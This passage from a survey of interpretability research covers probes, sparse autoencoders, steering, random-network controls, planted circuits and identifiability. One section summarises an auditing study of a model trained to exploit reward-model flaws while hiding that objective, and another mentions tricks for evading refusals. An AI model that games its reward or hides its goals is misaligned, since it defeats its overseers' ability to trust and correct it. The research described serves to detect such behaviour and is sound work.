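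### Detecting harmful requests and other properties

Ordinary probes are a stronger baseline for SAEs than labelled features are. A probe can weigh every number in the activation vector, but researchers had hoped that SAE features would be better inputs when there were few examples or the labels were unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: scarce data, rare positive cases, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

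Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. The SAE probes won on some, as expected when comparing several methods on so many datasets. In a more useful test, they added SAE probes to the ordinary methods and found no consistent gain. SAEs did help them find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but they could then get similar results with simpler tools.

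Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It trained detectors for harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of requests absent from training. The SAE-based detectors did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. The result is evidence against the idea that splitting activations into SAE features first makes them more useful for this task, but not against looking inside models, since the linear probes also read internal activations.

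### Why a true description can lose

A direction in a model's activations can be described correctly and still be worse than a probe at a detection task. Suppose a direction tracks negation in film reviews, and later layers use it that way. Of 100 negative reviews, 30 are negative because of phrases like "not good", and the other 70 contain words like "dreadful". A perfect negation detector finds 30 of the 100, while a probe that combines signs of negation, harsh adjectives and complaints about ticket prices may find 90.

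Prompting has a different advantage for steering, which is that developers trained these models to respond to prompts, as Jørgensen and Hansen note. An instruction to mention baseball can affect every layer, and the model can follow it in a sentence where baseball fits. A steering vector usually adds the same push at every token, even when the next word couldn't have anything to do with baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in controlled damage and doubt it will be much use in products, but they value it in research as a way to test whether a label is right.

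Outperforming simpler methods proves little about the mechanism either. The successful vectors in *Improved Representation Steering* came from training that rewarded the desired output, which doesn't require finding directions the model normally uses. Training might even find a direction that acts through a pathway dormant in ordinary text, like the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found by patching. To support a claim about the mechanism, researchers would have to show that the same direction is active when the unsteered model produces the behaviour, and that removing it then prevents the behaviour.

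### Searching for a hidden objective

Steering and detection start with a known target, but an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. A method that helps the auditor decide where to look could therefore be valuable even if a simple probe would do better once the problem has been identified.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a language model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about such flaws, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited flaws left out of this second stage. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its parameters and training data,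 and all three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This test was fair in that the teams couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit a known answer. But it doesn't show how much looking at activations helped, because the successful teams could also read training documents that described the flaws in plain English. The natural comparison would have been a team with the training data but no access to the model's internals. There was also only one team in the unsuccessful condition, so differences in skill or luck could have affected the result.

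During the development of Claude Opus 4.6, written descriptions of the model's activations led Anthropic's researchers to half-translated training data behind its puzzling Russian answers. A simpler method would have been to search the training data for prompts and answers in different languages. To find out whether the descriptions saved time, researchers would have to give the same puzzling answers to auditors who didn't have the descriptions.

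### The case against mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole attempt to explain models through neurons and circuits is mistaken, not just the use of SAEs. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, whose overall behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and they think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of trying to understand the neurons one at a time.

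They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were adequate, they argue, engineers could have built a much smaller model.

This is a strong objection to explaining an entire model in a paragraph. It has less force against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short because it leaves out everything else the model does. The account of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John fits in a few lines and correctly predicted which extra sentence would make the model err. But it failed its own completeness test, and it matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

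They also point to the field's record. In one case, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but on another dataset the same neuron responded to quite different sentences. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does a single task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The first explanations were too broad in both cases, but researchers discovered this by testing them on new inputs, which they could not have done with a mere redescription.

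The essay's judgement that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after Opus 4.6, although one case of faulty data is a modest return on a decade of work. Later papers on SAE steering also weaken the complaint that SAE features are useless for control, but prompting still works better unless someone is trying to override the prompt.

The AI Frontiers essay instead recommends representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activation without explaining how the network produces them. Representation engineering should be held to the same standard. AxBench tested one of its early methods, linear artificial tomography, which looks for the main direction among differences between activations. It averaged 0.127 on steering, below the SAE features at 0.165, and 0.712 on detection, slightly above their 0.695. Directions trained for the purpose did far better,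 so representation engineering now has better methods than this one. But the essay's analogy with meteorology gives no way to predict which patterns will be useful, and steering vectors also fail on individual inputs, the rare cases that most concern Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### Judging interpretability by measurable tasks

Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind drew a different lesson from their team's negative results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or rephrasing the prompt. It recommends more complicated methods, such as training an SAE, only if they do better than the simple ones.

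Testing a tool on tasks with right answers protects researchers against becoming attached to it because its output looks meaningful. For years, people judged SAEs mainly by whether they reconstructed activations accurately and produced features with sensible labels. Both measures could improve without making SAEs better at detecting harmful requests, a problem that such tests would have exposed sooner.

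The approach depends on how well the task represents the real problem. Joshi and colleagues accept the value of measurable tasks but argue that researchers also need causal reasoning to say when success on one task will carry over to another. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model refuse 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests. This shows that the intervention works on requests like those, but new tricks for getting round the model's refusals might act on parts of the computation that the vector doesn't affect. Researchers can check this by setting aside several kinds of trick while developing the vector and testing it on them afterwards. If the vector fails on some, the benchmark score won't be enough to explain why, but knowing how the model normally produces refusals may help.

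## Control tests on random networks and on networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a method for interpreting networks by trying it on a network where they already know the answer. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about negation, so a method that finds a learned "negation circuit" there has produced a false positive. If researchers build such a circuit into a network and the method misses it, the result is a false negative. They need both tests, because a method could pass the first by never reporting a circuit and the second by always reporting one.

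### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 5 per cent of tests on noise come out positive, 1,000 tests will give about 50 positive results. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out the usual correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests.

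*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random parameters. The researchers ran the network on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer, they tested the directions along which these averages varied most for correlation with the sentence's sentiment. Several correlations were nominally significant, although the network had never been trained. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

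The correlations were individually weak, so correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the probe probably used real information. Even a random network gives "dreadful" the same starting vector every time, so the average over a sentence retains some trace of its words, and a probe can learn which traces go with negative reviews. Its success doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

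### Comparing a network with random copies

The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks as well. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as the probe's accuracy, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where *B* is the number of random networks. With 99 of them, *p* is 0.01 if none matches the trained network and 0.05 if four do. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If it were no different from the others, each of the 100 networks would be equally likely to have the top score, so the trained network would come first by luck one time in 100.

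The researchers tried this with 100 random networks in each of three experiments. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can recover it from both trained and random networks.

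The sentiment result shows that beating chance is too low a standard for this kind of probe, but it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference.

Testing several layers also raises the risk of a false positive, as in the salmon study. The simplest correction keeps the overall risk to 5 per cent across BERT's 12 layers by requiring *p* to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each layer. With 100 random networks, *p* can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

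Probes read the board far more accurately from Othello-GPT than from a random network. The difference is so large because finding a disc's current colour from a list of moves requires working out the flips, whereas the words of a review reveal much of its sentiment. Random networks are therefore most useful as a control when the property is hard to read from the input.

### Choosing what to randomise

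Randomising every parameter is often too easy a comparison. Training changes almost everything about a network, so the trained network may do better for reasons unrelated to the claim. In a third experiment, *Dead Salmons* tested whether probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. It kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them, so the comparison measured what those layers contributed.

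Before any layer had run, the word vectors accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was much too large to be due to chance. So training improved the later layers' record of where places are, but most of what the probe read there was already in the word vectors. A researcher who compared the trained network with a fully random one might have credited the layers with all of it.

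Other null models can be used to test other things. Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on that block. A copy saved early in training can show whether the result appears before the model has learned much. A random rotation of the activations preserves all distances and angles but mixes the neurons together. An ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation and do just as well, so the rotation is useless as a control for such probes. But it would be a good control for Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. If labellers also reported one main job for most directions after the rotation, the finding would not be evidence that the network's own neurons are special.

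### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used random networks to test methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an image classifier's decision. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A classifier with random parameters no longer recognises anything, so a map of the reasons for its decision should change.

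Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Guided Backpropagation starts from the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, and earlier theoretical work suggested that this partly reconstructs the input image. Maps of plain gradients and maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, did change.

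The results were mixed for the gradient multiplied by the input and for integrated gradients, two of the methods that people recommend instead of attention heatmaps. For example, four pixels at the edge of a white digit on a black background might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 1 and −2, the products are 0, 0, 1 and −2. Random gradients of −1, 2, −3 and 1 give 0, 0, −3 and 1. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, because the products for black pixels are always zero, but the signs are reversed. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, but when they took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Someone who looks only at where the map is bright could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

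Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. On a picture of a zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

A method can also fail such a test because of the images used. If a picture contains only one object, an accurate map for a trained network may outline that object, and the map for a random network may outline it too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. It passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did, so its earlier failure was partly due to the choice of data.

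Passing a parameter-randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier changed a lot when the parameters were randomised, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. But a program could use the parameters only to seed a random number generator and then colour the pixels at random. Its maps would change completely whenever the parameters changed, yet they would explain nothing about the classifier.

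### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model labelled a sample of features from each SAE. To score a label, the researchers highlighted tokens in several passages, correctly in some and wrongly in others, and had the language model use the label to tell which passages were highlighted correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect label 1.

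For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The paper gives scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each version, two for every layer studied. Scores in the trained model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 and averaged 0.85. In a version with trained word vectors but random layers, they ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 and averaged 0.87. The researchers also tested a version that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, which left nothing consistent to label. Scores there were close to 0.5, so the scoring procedure can detect meaningless labels. The random versions of smaller models scored noticeably lower than those of the largest model.

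One possible reason for the high scores is that random layers preserve the structure of the text. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few word-related directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each *z* is a strength and each *d* a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not their strengths. If d₁ was active on the word "record", Wd₁ will be too, and an SAE may find it. One feature from a random layer had a label about "record" that scored 0.97. The label was accurate, but it described a word in the input rather than anything the network had learned to compute. Toy experiments suggested that random networks may also make activations sparser than the input, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

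Labels can also make simple features sound abstract. In another random version, a feature at layer 20 had a label about people or entities with authority over something. The examples that activated it most strongly all contained "Stark", as in the town of Starkville and the superhero Tony Stark.

The trained model did differ from the random ones in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a feature is active on only one token and increases as the activity spreads over more. Among the examples from layers 16 to 28, entropy was between 0.41 and 0.74 in the trained model, but no higher than 0.15 with random layers. Entropy was also high in the version with a new random vector for every token, so it isn't enough by itself to distinguish the trained model. The trained model's distinctive features were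 active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average label score can't show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model alone. One baseline fixed the features' directions at random values, another did the same with the parameters that determine when each feature is active, and a third allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. Results for the baselines and ordinary SAEs were:

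| Measure | Baseline | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The ordinary SAEs had at most a small advantage, but the baselines still learned a lot. With random directions, the SAE could still learn when to activate each feature. The third baseline required a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. The comparison shows that good scores don't depend on learning the right directions, which matters for anyone who takes those directions to be the model's own features. It doesn't show that the features' activity is meaningless.

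### What a passed test leaves open

A null model can only expose a mistake that affects the statistic being measured. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example in which researchers fitted a map from one network's activations to another's. They accepted the map if it predicted the second network's activations well or if linear CKA, a standard similarity score, was above 0.5. But CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map. Rotating the map at random ruined its predictions but left the CKA score unchanged.

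In language models, this procedure accepted 12 of 20 null cases. The researchers then changed an activation in the first network, used the map to make the corresponding change in the second, and checked whether it had the same effect on the second network's output. This test rejected all the null cases and accepted the genuine map in all four comparisons.

The same study shows that a method can reject every null case and still accept many doubtful explanations. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They linked each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 artificial features they tried, including random directions and features that were almost never active.

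They then took the most strongly linked features and removed each one's contribution on new text. If a feature helps to predict "record", removing it should harm predictions of "record" more than other predictions. The researchers calculated

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

where ΔL_C is the increase in prediction error on the linked token and ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere. They counted the link as supported if *S* was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. For example, increases of 0.05 and 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01 give *S* = 4, which passes.

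Of the 405 features that could be tested in this way, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about as active. The original links were therefore informative, but more than half of the features showed no evidence of a specific effect on the linked token. The pass rate ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across the four layers. Some features may have failed because other parts of the model compensated for their removal. The artificial features were also easy to reject, since even the noisy copies of real features had lost most of their link to the token. A more demanding null would keep the link but remove the feature's effect on later layers.

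### A microprocessor with known wiring

Tests on known mechanisms can reveal incorrect descriptions of parts as well as false negatives. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Engineers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could reproduce the voltage on every wire while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

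Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Somewhat under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and about as many were necessary for all three. Some were necessary for only one game, and a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have called one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the games are stored in cartridges, and the transistors carry out basic operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that any game might use. The experiment correctly identified transistors that a game depended on, but it didn't show what they did.

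Some transistors' activity was also related to the brightness of the image on the screen, though their connection to brightness was very indirect. This resembles labelling a neuron from the inputs that activate it. In both experiments, the measurements were accurate and the natural interpretation was wrong. Testing more games would probably have helped with the "Donkey Kong transistors", since any new game that used the same operation would also have failed without them.

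A chip is an imperfect substitute for a neural network. Engineers designed it to have separate parts with definite functions, which should make it easier to understand. But its behaviour depends on a program stored elsewhere, while most of what a language model does depends on its own learned parameters. The study is better evidence about the limits of these experiments than about how often they would fail on a transformer.

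### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can build a transformer with a known mechanism using Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023. Tracr turns a short program into the transformer's parameters without any training. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For "x a x x", the answers are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The transformer marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the positions up to and including the current one.

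This head gives every token in its average the same attention weight. A heatmap of the weights would correctly show that the head is averaging, but not that "x" matters. To find that out, a researcher would have to look at the values the head moves, or change an "x" to another letter and see the answer change. Because the program is known, we can be certain that the heatmap alone is an incomplete description.

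Compiled networks are quite unlike trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable in the program its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of the parameters are zero. InterpBench, a set of test networks published by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is meant to be more realistic. Its networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, but they are also trained so that interchange interventions change their output as they would change the program's, and so that parts outside the planted circuit do not affect the output.

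Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time, recovered the planted circuits more accurately than a simple, faster approximation based on gradients. A more careful version of the approximation came close to ACDC. Without planted circuits, it would have been hard to tell whether two methods disagreed because one was wrong or because they had found different but equally good circuits.

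MIB, Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, includes an InterpBench network, but most of its tests use ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. It also tests whether methods can locate a variable from a given algorithm. The best results on this test came from a search that uses the algorithm to find directions whose patches have the predicted effect, whereas SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can also find directions the model doesn't normally use, so a high score on this test is weaker evidence than recovering a planted circuit.

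Korznikov and colleagues directly measured how many known features SAEs recover. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the right number of features and the right average number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if the SAE contained a direction close to it.

When all features were equally common, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active on every input (TopK) recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so this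 measure did not show which SAE had recovered more features.

Earlier tests were more encouraging partly because they were easier. Heap and colleagues also used artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and found that an SAE could recover nearly all of them with the right sparsity setting. Their data had 2 features per dimension, compared with 32 in Korznikov and colleagues' test. With 32 per dimension, an SAE can approximate an activation by combining features that didn't produce it. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model, or whether its activations are sums of independent features, so these percentages can't be used to estimate what share of Claude's features an SAE has found.

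Planted circuits have a similar limitation. In GPT-2, backup heads take over when researchers remove the name mover heads, but InterpBench's training rules out such backups outside the circuit. A method that finds the planted circuit may therefore still miss backup components in a network that has them. Failure on a network with a planted circuit is more informative than success, provided that the method doesn't depend on something the network lacks, such as superposition. If a method can't find a circuit when nothing else in the network affects the output, there is little reason to trust it in a network where many other parts affect the output.

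## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, they know which explanation is right. In an ordinary trained network they have to infer it, and several explanations may pass every test they run. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the available evidence, apart from versions that differ in ways that don't matter, such as the same circuit with its neurons listed in another order.

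A network with two hidden neurons shows how identifiability can fail. The inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and the network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, 3 − 2a − 2b)

output = 6 − 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0s | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two 1s | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher counts a neuron as on whenever its activation is above zero. Then h₁ is on if at least one input is 1 (OR), h₂ is on unless both are 1 (NAND), and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. A colleague instead counts a neuron as on only when its activation is at its highest value. Then h₁ detects two 1s (AND), h₂ detects two 0s (NOR), and the output is 1 when neither neuron is on. Both readings match every row of the table, but they describe different algorithms.

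An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but overwrite h₁ with 0, its value when both inputs are 0. Since h₂ is still 1, the output is 6 − 0 − 2 = 4, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. The AND–NOR reading predicts this, because neither detector is on. The OR–NAND reading predicts 0, because h₁ is now off. The AND–NOR reading also predicts the result of every other swap in this network, so one more kind of experiment is enough to choose between the two readings here.

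### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such experiments are enough, using trained networks so small that they could search them exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they labelled the neurons with logic gates in every way consistent with the activations, as in the two readings above. This gave an average of 535.8 complete labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

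They then started from the algorithm instead, writing down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searching for sets of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. The swaps that settled the two-neuron example therefore could not identify the algorithm or its location in this network.

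The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit may still work with a useless connection added, and both versions then count toward the total. But the two algorithms in the second search really are different, and both had perfect scores.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect was no longer significant beyond four functions. Learning more functions may leave a network less spare capacity for alternative explanations.

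Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour. Each of these, joined to all the earlier layers, forms a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. The networks in these experiments are still very far from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

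### Matching any network to any algorithm

In those searches, each variable of the algorithm had to correspond to a set of whole neurons. Researchers who study language models usually allow more freedom. They train a rotation of the activations so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the variable, swap those coordinates between two inputs, and rotate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function φ, however complicated, may take the place of the rotation. The intervention is then

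h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions, some φ makes the network respond to every swap between real inputs exactly as the algorithm does. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
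- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random parameters almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

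The sentence about Mary and John shows roughly why the theorem holds. The algorithm has one variable, the place of the repeated name. If we take that variable from the sentence about Anna and Tom and everything else from the sentence about Mary and John, we get a combination of coordinates that no real sentence produces. φ⁻¹ must map this combination to an activation, but the definition doesn't restrict which one. Some activation makes the model answer "John", as the algorithm requires, so φ⁻¹ can use that one. Because no two sentences have the same activations, φ can store the required answer for every combination this way. The map then computes the answer, and the model only has to output it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

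They also tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. For φ they used a reversible neural network with up to eight layers, and they tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In models of every size with random parameters, the maps predicted the results of swaps with 100 per cent accuracy. Those models can't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training, and the maps matched them to the algorithm too, though less accurately.

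The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal, then tried to map it to an algorithm that copies the first input and does everything else in one step. No map got much above 50 per cent accuracy. They think their maps were too simple, since the network did seem to retain the first input. The language-model maps also had low accuracy when tested on names absent from their training data. A map that works only for familiar names does not identify a general variable for the position of the repeated name.

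### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Results from the largest Pythia model support this. The eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every training step, and even before training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. A linear map can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

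The restriction assumes, however, that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite increasing evidence that some information isn't stored that way. With Othello-GPT, a researcher limited to linear maps would reject a correct account of the board stated in terms of colour, because the model has a direction for "mine" and "yours" but none for "black" and "white".

Requiring the map to be linear does not prevent false matches either. Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions, which combine an unused coordinate with a dormant one, are linear. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, the linear map scored higher on the task than the model itself did, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. The small XOR network still had 159 placements even though each variable had to occupy whole neurons, which restricts location more than linearity does.

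Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear storage. Elsewhere, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, the same problem that researchers had with powerful probes. But researchers can check a particular map without solving that problem. Training the same kind of map on copies of the network with random weights shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself, and testing it on new names shows whether it generalizes. A nonlinear map that passed both checks would be better evidence than an unchecked linear one.

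### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about a real case, in which both sides examined the same kind of network in great detail. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call the symmetric group S₅, and combining two of them is called multiplication. Each neuron in the network's one hidden layer adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other, and sets negative totals to zero. The output layer uses the results to score each of the 120 shuffles.

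Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network combines shuffles by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They call such an assignment a representation, which is unrelated to the term's meaning in interpretability. The simplest interesting one for S₅ gives each shuffle the number 1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-card swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices of the two inputs and scores each candidate by how well its matrix matches the product. With the standard representation, the score is the number of cards that the candidate puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4 and every other shuffle scores at most 2, because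 if four of the five cards are in the right place, the fifth must be too.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks of the same design and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts shuffles into a few classes. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position *k*, and the second moves the card in position *m* to position 1. In one of their examples, a neuron receives 2k − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2m from the second:

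(2k − 6) + (6 − 2m) = 2(k − m)

The total is zero exactly when *k* equals *m*, meaning that the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The neuron is active when *k* is larger than *m*, and a partner neuron with the opposite signs is active when *k* is smaller. If either is active, the combined shuffle does not take position 5 to position 1, and the output layer can lower the scores of the 24 shuffles that do, which form a coset. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and neurons for all of them would rule out every shuffle but the right one.

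Both accounts fit the network's parameters because the numbers a neuron would use to sort shuffles by position can also be calculated from the matrices. We can write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if it moves the card in position *j* to position *i*, and 0s elsewhere. The neuron's number for the second shuffle, 6 − 2m, is then a weighted sum of the table's first row, with weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The matrices of the standard representation come from the same table, and because the weights add up to zero, the sum can be calculated from those matrices alone. In one of the S₅ networks in *A Toy Model of Universality*, the two learned representations explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in the input and output parameters. We would expect much the same result if the neurons were sorting shuffles by position, so the close fit isn't evidence for matrices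 over cosets. The fit to the output scores was much looser, at 59 per cent.

### Judging accounts by what they can prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. In the standard representation, every shuffle rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A circuit gives each point a number by projecting it onto one fixed direction (−4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in the example above), and each neuron compares two of these numbers. A group of neurons shares the same numbers, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. So the matrices do appear in the network, but they act by moving these five points, which is why the neurons seem to sort shuffles by position.

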